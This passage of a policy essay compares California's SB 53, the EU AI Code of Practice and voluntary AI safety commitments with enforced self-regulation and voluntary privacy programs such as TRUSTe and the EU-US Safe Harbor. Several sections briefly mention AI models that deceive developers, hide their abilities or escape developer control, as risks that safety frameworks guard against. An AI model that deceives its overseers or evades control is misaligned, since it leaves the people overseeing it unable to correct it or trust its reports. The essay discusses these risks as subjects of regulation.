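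Critics object that compliance costs favor big companies, and supporters point to the exemptions for smaller developers in the state frontier laws. Senator Scott Wiener also paired the rules in SB 53 with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that would offer start-ups and academic researchers free or cheap access. But exemptions weaken the collective-action argument. Under SB 53, a developer with $400 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework, however powerful its model, so it could undercut a larger rival that does.

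Opponents also warn of regulatory capture, in which the companies that a law covers shape it to their own advantage. Critics cited by DCNews see the big AI companies' support for safety rules as a way to raise costs for everyone else. A more charitable explanation, from the collective-action argument, is that a company may want a rule for everyone because it would fall behind its competitors if it were careful alone. Big companies would ask for regulation under either explanation, so OpenAI's request for it doesn't show which one is right.

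The details of a law are better evidence. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) notes that the law also lacks the third-party audits included in SB 1047. This looks more like companies reducing their own duties than big companies burdening small ones.

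Supporters answer that industry has even more influence over a voluntary code. Gellman and Dixon found that privacy self-regulators typically wrote their rules in secret, with few or no consumer representatives on their boards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House accord lets AI companies define the scope of their own oversight. Companies can also weaken a bill, but the successive drafts are public, so voters can at least see what legislators removed.

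Rubinstein found the general debate inconclusive because each side raised objections the other couldn't answer. He preferred a mixture in which industry helps write the rules and the government approves and enforces them.

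## The case for laws that bind companies to their own safety plans

The mixture Rubinstein preferred resembles an older idea, enforced self-regulation. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed it in 1982 as a way to control corporate crime and later developed it with Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a system in which each company writes its own rules and a public agency ratifies them, then enforces them if the company fails to.

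Suppose a mining company writes a rule that nobody may enter a new tunnel until an engineer has checked the roof. The mine inspectorate can send the rule back if it thinks the check is too weak. Once the inspectorate approves the rule, breaking it is illegal, even though the legislature never voted on roof checks. The company's own safety staff do most of the inspecting, and in Braithwaite's 1982 proposal they had to tell the government whenever managers overruled them.

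Binding companies to their own safety plans keeps two advantages of self-regulation: companies know their own operations, and they can revise the rules quickly. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) gives an example of slow legislation from EU privacy law. By the time legislators required consent for cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize visitors, companies had other ways to track people, such as identifiers built into people's devices.

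### The ladder of sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite advise agencies to start with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. They draw the options as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common at the bottom. Civil penalties are near the top, with criminal penalties or the loss of a license above them, according to Regulatory Frontlines (2020), a blog about regulation. An agency should also relent once a company starts to cooperate.

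The severe sanctions matter even if the agency rarely uses them. A mine operator that could lose its license will probably fix a roof after a phone call, while one that risks only a small fine may wait until it is fined. Braithwaite writes that showing this capacity to escalate motivates companies to solve problems cooperatively at the bottom of the pyramid.

A second pyramid ranks types of regulation. A government can leave an industry to regulate itself, move to enforced self-regulation if that fails, and write its own detailed rules if that fails too. California's SB 53 moved AI developers from the bottom of this pyramid to roughly the middle by making their voluntary safety frameworks a legal duty. But its penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas the European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model.

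### When a plan is better than a rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines laws that make companies plan how to reach a public goal but let them choose the methods. It covers food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

A government that wants to prevent food poisoning from fish could require every processor to install a particular kind of refrigerator, which is technology-based regulation. It could limit the bacteria in the finished product, which is performance-based regulation. Or it could require each processor to work out where its fish might spoil, decide how to prevent that, and keep records of doing so. Coglianese and Lazer call this last approach management-based regulation.

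They prefer a technology rule where companies are similar enough to use the same technology, and a performance rule where the government can measure results at reasonable cost. Planning duties make the most sense where neither is true, as in fish processing, where companies handle different species in different ways and inspectors can't test every fillet.

Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because catastrophes are too rare to serve as a measure of safety. It fits the first less well, because the state laws cover only a handful of developers, which build similar models by similar methods. But those methods change quickly, so a safeguard that suits every developer this year may no longer suit any of them next year. If governments had a reliable test of whether a model could escape its developer's control, Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning would support requiring models to pass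 it.

Management-based regulation also demands a lot of the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that officials have to intervene at several stages of production and that people disagree about what "good management" is.

The best-known test of whether planning requirements work comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Starting around 1990, 14 US states required manufacturing plants to write plans for preventing pollution. Massachusetts, for one, didn't require plants to carry theirs out. In a 2007 study of about 31,000 plants, the environmental economist Lori Bennear compared the change in emissions at plants under these laws with the change at plants in other states. She used the same federal emissions reports as King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care.

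Plants required by law to make plans cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% relative to other plants, but the effect faded after about six years. The plants may have found the cheap improvements first, or planning may have become routine. Unlike the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, these plants couldn't choose whether to take part, which makes the comparison more convincing. But states that chose to pass a planning law may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways.

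*Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash, 2005) also warned that although such strategies could produce positive results, these would not be large or reliable enough for environmental policy to depend mainly on them.

### Safe harbors for children's websites

US privacy law has used a similar arrangement since 2000. Under COPPA, an industry group or another organization can write guidelines for children's websites and ask the FTC to approve them as a "safe harbor". A website that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's own rule.

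The FTC invites public comment on each application and has 180 days to decide. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the federal rule does. Each program must review its members' practices at least once a year and discipline members that break the guidelines. Since a 2012 revision, programs have had to send the FTC an annual summary of those reviews.

Campbell, in *Industry Self-Regulation of Online Privacy*, sees some advantages in this safe harbor design, although she had concluded in 1999 that self-regulation of online privacy was unlikely to succeed. In her view, a safe harbor can use the industry's knowledge while holding every member to a minimum standard, and public comment and FTC approval provide further safeguards. The FTC had approved six safe harbor programs when she wrote.

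Companies can benefit a lot from belonging to a safe harbor program. In 2016 New York's attorney general found illegal tracking on children's websites run by four companies. Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid a total of $835,000, but Hasbro paid no penalty because it was a member of such a program.

Most of the evidence suggests that the programs don't check their members strictly. In 2018 Irwin Reyes and colleagues published automated tests of 5,855 free Android apps for children. Apps with safe harbor certification did no better overall than the rest. The tests could identify only potential violations, and certified apps were a small part of the sample, but enforcement cases also suggest weak oversight. In 2017 TRUSTe, which ran one of the programs, paid New York $100,000 after the attorney general found that it hadn't properly checked children's websites for trackers. In 2021 another program,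 run by Aristotle International, left the scheme after FTC staff raised concerns that it wasn't monitoring its members enough.

Incentives help explain this, because the programs earn fees from the companies they certify, and a company that finds one program too strict can go to another. FTC approval ensures that the written guidelines are good enough, but not that anyone applies them strictly. In 2025 the FTC revised its rule again to require programs to publish lists of their members and report more about their disciplinary actions, which should make lax programs easier to spot.

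### California and the EU

California's approach comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts published in June 2025 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for their advice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, is named after the approach, which it credits to the California Report. Under this approach, developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government gets the means to check their claims. One of the study's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the California Report and has since joined Anthropic.

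Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. *Trust but Verify* therefore presents SB 53 as both a safety measure and a source of evidence for later laws.

Under SB 53's penalty clause, as reproduced by Public.Law, a large developer commits a violation simply by failing to comply with its own framework. A developer that promises to run a test before every launch and then skips it could owe a penalty even if the model harms nobody. Before SB 53, the state would generally have had to show that the broken promise had deceived people.

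The EU relies more on a shared text. Independent experts drafted its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is optional, but providers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others have to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

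That chapter requires each signatory to write its own safety framework, but it specifies more of the contents than SB 53 does. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, and they must use outside evaluators in some cases.

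| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Government approval | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal | Each company | Yes | Company safety staff, with the agency behind them |
| COPPA safe harbors | Industry groups and other organizations | Yes, by the FTC | The organization that runs the program |
| California SB 53 | Each large developer | No | None by outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts wrote the Code; each signatory writes a framework | For the Code, but not for each framework | AI Office, with outside evaluators in some cases |

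California left out the step in which an agency approves the company's rules. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but it can't reject the framework just because the safeguards are weak.

### Weak plans and changed plans

Gallagher argues against this arrangement in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Her main example is Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but doesn't bind the company to particular safeguards at each level.

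A penalty for broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a month of testing before every launch risks a penalty if it later skips the tests to keep up with a rival. If it commits only to "appropriate" testing, it can skip most of that month and argue that it kept its word. Raising the penalty makes a specific commitment more believable, but it also gives developers more reason to choose a vague one. A higher penalty therefore works best alongside a legal minimum for what the plan must contain.

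SB 53 does set some minimums, but they are mostly subjects that a developer's framework must cover. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer uses national and international standards, assesses thresholds of dangerous capability and applies safeguards. The statute also requires sections on cybersecurity, internal governance and the use of outside assessors, among other subjects. A developer has to explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release, but it can set the threshold wherever it likes.

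OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses for both SB 53 and the EU Code, shows how much discretion a company can keep when the law binds it to a plan it wrote itself. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts and will apply safeguards "as appropriate". The framework defines three tiers for loss of control but calls most of that system exploratory. A court could more easily enforce some of its other commitments, such as publishing material changes within 30 days.

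Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, thinks SB 53's lack of detailed standards is arguably a strength while the technology is changing so fast. Gallagher partly agrees, but she doesn't want the companies to write the standards either. She points to financial accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board.

OpenAI itself wants the law to be more specific in at least one area. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That duty would apply whatever a company put in its framework.

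SB 53 also lets companies change a framework when it becomes inconvenient, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A developer could drop a safeguard on June 1, launch a model on June 2 and explain the change on July 1. Critics can object once the change is published, but by then the model may have been in use for a month. Requiring notice before the launch would fix this, though developers might then need an exception for urgent security changes.

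Developers also judge for themselves whether they have reached their own thresholds, a weakness that outside review addresses. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original voluntary policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. But Gallagher points out that if a plan is designed to be easy to follow, an auditor will probably find that the company followed it.

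### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public dispute about the own-framework clause began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI's safety report for the model, said the company was treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity risk for the first time, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. At that level, OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities.

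The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by launching without those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones.

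OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start, but it published its clarification along with the model, when it could have corrected the framework beforehand. If companies can settle ambiguities in their own favor at launch, the clause will restrain them very little. After the Hugging Face hack in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models it used internally.

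In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. By then OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, with its risk tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier in its published reports. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

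The missing tiers alone don't prove a violation. In the framework, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments at launch, but it doesn't explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. The case for a violation is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and likelihood of such harm, and SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. OpenAI may have broken the publication duty if it made that assessment and left it out of its reports, or its own framework if it never made the assessment.

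Outsiders can't tell which. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to see what the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and have the same right to sue as the regulator. The Midas Project can compare OpenAI's published documents, but it has none of these powers. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the clause, and in February his office declined to say whether it was investigating.

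California had announced no penalty under the own-framework clause by early December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, though the complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which sounds much like a claim under SB 53.

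The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, it would need to prove 400 violations against a defendant to reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. The state is also asking for court orders against OpenAI, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide. That may be one reason Bonta chose the older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

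## How voluntary privacy programs performed

US companies started several voluntary privacy programs between 1997 and 2000. No privacy statute backed most of the promises, so the programs show what companies do when they write their own rules and can leave whenever they like.

Gellman and Dixon, who wrote the main history of these programs, are privacy advocates (Dixon runs the World Privacy Forum), and they count any program that disappeared as a failure. That standard is questionable, because a program can close when a law replaces it, or survive without doing much good. They also don't review TRUSTe, which lasted longer than most.

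| Program | Began | What members promised | Policing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | To limit sales of non-public information about people | Yearly outside reviews | Closed in September 2001 |
| TRUSTe seal | 1997 | To follow TRUSTe's privacy standards | Reviews by TRUSTe, with outside auditors if it suspected a breach | Survived, and became a for-profit company in 2008 |
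| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | To post a privacy policy and offer choice, access and security | None | Little sign of activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 1999 | To follow its own posted policy and BBBOnline's standards | Questionnaire, monitoring and a complaints service | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | To let people opt out of targeted ads | Audits, and complaints through TRUSTe | Two members by 2002; revived around 2008 |

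### Promises and endings

The Individual Reference Services Group had 14 members, including Equifax, Experian and LexisNexis. In December 1997 the FTC recommended giving the group's principles a chance, although the principles gave people no way to see the public records that members held about them. The group required a yearly review of each member and a public summary of the results. Gellman and Dixon found signs on its website that some reviews took place, but no reports showing how thorough the reviews were.

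When the group closed, its lawyer said the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act now regulated the same information. The FTC's rules under the act treated credit bureaus as financial institutions and restricted the reuse of identifying details from credit files, which look-up companies relied on. The group had sued to overturn those rules and lost in April 2001. Gellman and Dixon therefore go too far in calling the lawyer's statement deceptive because the members weren't financial institutions. But the act didn't cover everything the members sold, and Gellman and Dixon may be right that the members had also tired of paying for the program.

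The Network Advertising Initiative is a clearer failure. It began with 12 companies, only a fraction of the industry. People opted out of members' targeted ads through a cookie in their browser, so anyone who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their opt-out. The group later admitted associate members that didn't have to follow its standards fully, and by 2006 they outnumbered the regular members. TRUSTe, which handled complaints, was itself a member for a year. It published less and less about those complaints and stopped reporting on them separately in 2006. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that the audits of members ever happened.

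The Online Privacy Alliance had more than 80 members by 1999. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, a report by FTC staff (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), noted that the alliance neither monitored its members nor punished them. But it had some influence, because the leading seal programs adapted its guidelines for their own rules.

A seal is a badge that a website can display if it meets the certifier's standards. BBBOnline, which belonged to the Council of Better Business Bureaus, ran the more demanding of the two main seal programs and published statistics on complaints. In 2000, however, it withdrew a decision under pressure from the company concerned and issued a more favorable one. Only 244 companies had its seal that May. Gellman and Dixon suspect that the strict requirements put others off.

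### The website surveys

The FTC began surveying websites' privacy statements in 1998, when its staff examined more than 1,400 sites. In 1999 Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran two similar surveys with industry funding. The FTC surveyed sites again in 2000 and published the results in *Privacy Online* (2000).

| Survey | Sites | Collected personal data | Any privacy statement | Privacy policy | All four fair practices |
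|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC 1998, all US commercial sites | 674 | 92% | 14% | 2% (comprehensive policies only) | Not measured |
| Culnan 1999, busy sites | 361 | 93% | 66% | 44% | 10% |
| FTC 2000, busy sites | 335 | 97% | 88% | 62% | 20% |
| FTC 1998, most popular sites | 111 | 97% | 71% | 44% (comprehensive policies only) | Not measured |
| Culnan 1999, top 100 | 100 | 99% | 93% | 81% | 22% |
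| FTC 2000, top 100 | 91 | 99% | 100% | 97% | 42% |

The rise from 14% to 88% exaggerates the progress, because the 1998 sample represented all commercial sites of interest to consumers and the later samples included only busy sites. Landesberg and Mazzarella warned against comparing the 1998 and 1999 samples directly. Among the most popular sites, which make a fairer comparison, the share with some privacy statement still rose from 71% to 100% in two years.

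The last column covers notice, choice, access and security, and the FTC's test for each was fairly lenient. To pass on notice, a site needed a privacy policy that said something about what data it collected, how it used the data, and whether it shared it with others. A site could pass even if its policy said it sold all the data it collected. For choice, a site had to let people refuse both marketing messages and the sharing of their data, or say that it did neither. For access, it had to offer to let people see, correct or delete some of their data. For security, any statement about taking security measures was enough.

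Of the busy sites that collected personal data, 55% passed the test for notice, 50% for choice, 43% for access and 55% for security. Only 20% passed all four. The surveys measured only what sites told their visitors. A site could promise security it didn't have, or protect data well without mentioning it.

Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point out that nearly all the top sites had a privacy policy by early 2000, even though no general federal law required one. A posted policy also gave the FTC a promise to enforce. In 1999, for example, it settled charges that GeoCities, a web-hosting company, had misrepresented why it collected personal information.

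It is less clear how much of this the programs caused. In 2000, 8% of busy sites displayed a seal, so most sites with a privacy policy had posted it without joining a seal program. The seals may have encouraged competitors to post policies too, but the FTC was also pressing companies to do so and warning that it might ask for a law. Later figures can't settle the question, because California began requiring commercial websites to post privacy policies in 2004.

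### The request for a law and its withdrawal

In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress to require all four practices on consumer websites and to let an agency write the detailed rules. The majority cited the 20% figure and how few sites had seals. Under existing law, the FTC generally couldn't make a site adopt a privacy policy.

Orson Swindle, one of the two opponents, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* that Culnan had used looser definitions than the FTC. In the closest available comparison, the share of busy sites addressing all four practices had risen from 10% to 25% in a year, and the share of top sites from 22% to 57%. Swindle also complained that the majority hadn't weighed the costs of a law. New rules under COPPA had just taken effect, and a lawyer quoted in the press expected them to cost her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year. Some small companies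 had already stopped serving children.

Swindle was right about the comparison, and the improvement was rapid. But even the 25% figure means that three-quarters of busy sites failed to meet a lenient standard in their written privacy policies.

Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, made a narrower proposal in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000). He would have required only clear notices, from shops as well as websites, and let customers choose the companies whose practices they liked. He also pointed out that the survey counted policies without measuring how customers responded to them.

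The FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request for a privacy law in October 2001. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) argued that nobody yet knew how to write a workable one. Banks had just sent out millions of notices under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and he called them a "blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He also thought it made little sense to regulate websites but not shops, and wanted better evidence on costs now that the internet was growing more slowly. He promised to increase the FTC's privacy resources by 50% and enforce existing laws.

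The bank notices were good evidence against another law based mainly on notice, but weaker evidence against the 2000 proposal's requirements for choice, access and security. Muris also praised industry for raising the share of sites with notices from 2% to 62% in two years, but the 2% was the share of all commercial sites with comprehensive policies, while the 62% was the share of busy sites with any kind of policy.

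According to Government Technology, the push for privacy bills in Congress had begun to weaken before Muris spoke, and even before the attacks of September 11.

Muris had hopes for the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a technical standard that let a browser read a site's privacy policy and block cookies its user didn't want. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined about 33,000 sites that used a short form of P3P and found errors on 11,176 of them, including 134 with TRUSTe certification. In 98% of the invalid policies, the errors led Internet Explorer, then a leading browser, to leave the site's cookies unblocked by default.

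### Did seals identify better websites?

The economist Benjamin Edelman (2006) tested whether a seal was a good reason to trust a site. Certifiers, like the COPPA safe harbors, depended on fees from the companies they certified, and Edelman noted that they earned nothing for turning an applicant away. Dishonest sites also had more to gain from a seal than sites that people already trusted.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman looked up SiteAdvisor's ratings for more than 500,000 popular sites from an internet provider's list. SiteAdvisor used automated tests to find sites with problems such as spam or harmful downloads. It rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The published version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that the gap remained among complex commercial sites, so the fact that simple sites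 rarely seek certification doesn't fully explain it. BBBOnline's stricter seal did somewhat better and was a slight positive sign of trustworthiness.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Spam and harmful downloads are also different from misuse of personal data, and about 95% of TRUSTe's sites had no bad rating. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This suggests that TRUSTe did check applicants, but a site could make those changes and still be worse than average.

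In 2014 the FTC alleged that, between 2006 and January 2013, TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised to conduct of companies it had certified. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of passing itself off as a nonprofit after it had stopped being one. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how it certifies companies.

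PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports the company's defense that it missed less than 10% of its scheduled reviews, all for customers with contracts longer than a year. Most of these customers had two-year contracts and were reviewed every other year. If this is accurate, TRUSTe did carry out most of its reviews. But someone looking at a seal couldn't tell that TRUSTe had skipped that year's review, and the FTC took about eight years to act.

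### The EU-US Safe Harbor

The Safe Harbor (separate from the COPPA safe harbors) gave companies a stronger reason to keep their promises, because the FTC could sue members that broke them. The US Department of Commerce and the European Commission agreed on it in 2000, after the EU had restricted the export of personal data to countries without adequate protection. A US company could receive European data if it certified to the department each year that it followed a set of privacy principles. The department kept a list of members but didn't audit them.

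Studies in 2001, 2004 and 2008 all found companies that falsely claimed to follow the rules. Chris Connolly, an Australian consultant, wrote the 2008 study. Of the 1,597 entries on the official list, he found only 348 organizations that met even the basic requirements. Another 206 falsely claimed on their websites to be members. By 2013 he had counted 427 false claims. According to Gellman and Dixon, the department's most visible response to the studies was a disclaimer that it couldn't guarantee the accuracy of its list. In 2010 German regulators told companies to check for themselves whether an American recipient complied.

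Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, tested the claims against the text of privacy policies. Law students read 249 policies, mostly collected in 2013, from social networks, dating sites, cloud-storage services and four other kinds of website. Only 27% claimed to meet any outside standard, most often the Safe Harbor, with 47 claims.

Policies that claimed Safe Harbor compliance contained, on average, 30% of the 19 terms that Marotta-Wurgler checked, and the best contained 11. Policies that made no such claim averaged 18%, but the difference may be because companies with better policies were more likely to join. Some companies may have followed rules that their policies didn't mention. But the Safe Harbor required companies to put much of this information in the policy, so leaving it out was often itself a breach.

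Other evidence is more favorable. Marotta-Wurgler cites interviews in which corporate privacy officers said the FTC's Safe Harbor cases had led companies to hire compliance staff. Julie Brill, a former FTC commissioner, called the agency's enforcement "deeply effective". The interviews show that some companies took the program seriously, but they come from leading firms, while Marotta-Wurgler's sample also includes small and obscure ones.

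Her data also support the argument that customers can discipline companies directly. None of the 17 pornography sites claimed to follow an outside standard, yet their policies met 68% of the FTC's recommendations on data sharing, compared with an average of 36%. Visitors to these sites have reason to want secrecy, and the sites may compete to offer it.

The Safe Harbor continued despite widespread non-compliance until October 2015, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the decision behind it. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, had complained about Facebook sending his data to the United States. The judges objected mainly to US government surveillance and Europeans' lack of legal remedies against it, and said they didn't need to examine the program's privacy principles.

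### AdChoices

Advertising companies tried self-regulation again when the FTC's interest revived. In 2009 an alliance of their trade associations published the principles behind AdChoices, a program that requires companies to label ads that are targeted using a person's browsing. The label is usually a small blue icon that links to an explanation and an opt-out. Enforcement is stronger than in the early Network Advertising Initiative because a Better Business Bureau program investigates companies and publishes its decisions.

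In 2011 Saranga Komanduri and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University checked ads on 100 leading websites and the privacy policies of Network Advertising Initiative members. Most members met some of the notice requirements, but the researchers found many breaches two years after the principles came out, mostly ads without the required link.

The same year, Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, tested the opt-outs of 64 members of the initiative. After he opted out, 33 companies left their tracking cookies in place. Many of them weren't breaking the initiative's rules, which required companies to stop targeting ads but let them keep collecting data. Even if every company had followed the rules, people who thought they had opted out of tracking would have been disappointed. Do Not Track, a proposed browser signal, was meant to let people opt out of tracking itself.

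### Why the programs fell short

Low membership is the easiest explanation to confirm. In 2000, seals appeared on 8% of busy sites, though the figure was 36% when sites were weighted by traffic. Low membership limited what the programs could do for the web as a whole, but it can't explain why members broke the rules.

Fading legal pressure may explain why several programs closed when they did. The Online Privacy Alliance showed little activity after 2001. Companies including IBM and AT&T founded the Privacy Leadership Initiative in 2000 and planned a campaign of at least $30 million, but it handed over its work in 2002. However, the FTC got its 20% result in early 2000, when the threat of a law was near its peak, and TRUSTe kept missing reviews for years after the FTC's interest revived. The threat of legislation seems to have persuaded companies to start programs and post notices, but not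 to have persuaded most of them to offer full protection.

Fees alone don't explain lax certification, because TRUSTe and BBBOnline both charged them, and only TRUSTe's sites did worse than average in Edelman's study. But a certifier that has useful standards and depends on fees may struggle to keep its customers, since BBBOnline closed its program while the more lenient TRUSTe survived. With only two programs to compare, it's hard to tell whether fees caused this outcome.

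The evidence on sanctions is also incomplete, because nobody tried regular enforcement. The Online Privacy Alliance had no sanctions. The FTC could enforce the Safe Harbor, but many members still didn't comply. The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009, nine years after the program began, and had brought 39 by the time of Marotta-Wurgler's study, mostly over false claims of current membership. More than 4,500 companies had used the program, so even if every case had involved a different member, the FTC would have acted against fewer than 1% of them. Such rare enforcement did not secure compliance, but the Safe Harbor's record can't show how much more members would have done under regular enforcement.

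## How voluntary commitments by AI developers have performed

AI developers signed their first joint safety commitments in July 2023, before the United States or the EU had a law on frontier models. They made further commitments in 2024 and 2026, and most leading developers also published their own safety policies. As with the early privacy programs, there was no legal penalty for breaking these promises when they were made, and companies decided for themselves how much evidence to publish.

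### What the companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple the following July. The more concrete of their eight commitments were to red-team models before release (try to make them misbehave), share information about risks with governments and one another, report what their models could and couldn't do, and protect model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Others, such as "advancing privacy", were vaguer commitments.

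The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any available at the time. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* in May 2024, and four joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025 (Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). The framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025), and this wording makes no exception for a company whose competitors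 continue to develop or deploy theirs.

Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists later ones from OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) and Magic, a smaller developer (July 2024). Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer won't release it until filters reliably block requests for such help.

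| Commitment | Signatories | Main promises | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Red-teaming, sharing information, protecting weights, public reporting | None | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a framework with thresholds, and stop if safeguards can't keep risks below them | February 2025 | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of internal and external control | None in the signed text; dates added in December | An auditor or evaluator that each company chooses |

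### Who kept the promises

The Seoul deadline is the easiest promise to check, and the Midas Project tracked compliance. The project found that six of the 16 original signatories had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies.

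Publishing a framework is a low standard, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores don't show that companies broke their word, since none had promised to meet nuclear-industry standards. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the signatories had promised something close to this in Seoul. Many wrote that they would avoid "severe" risks but gave no measurable condition.

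The frameworks could have been better even with the methods available at the time. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

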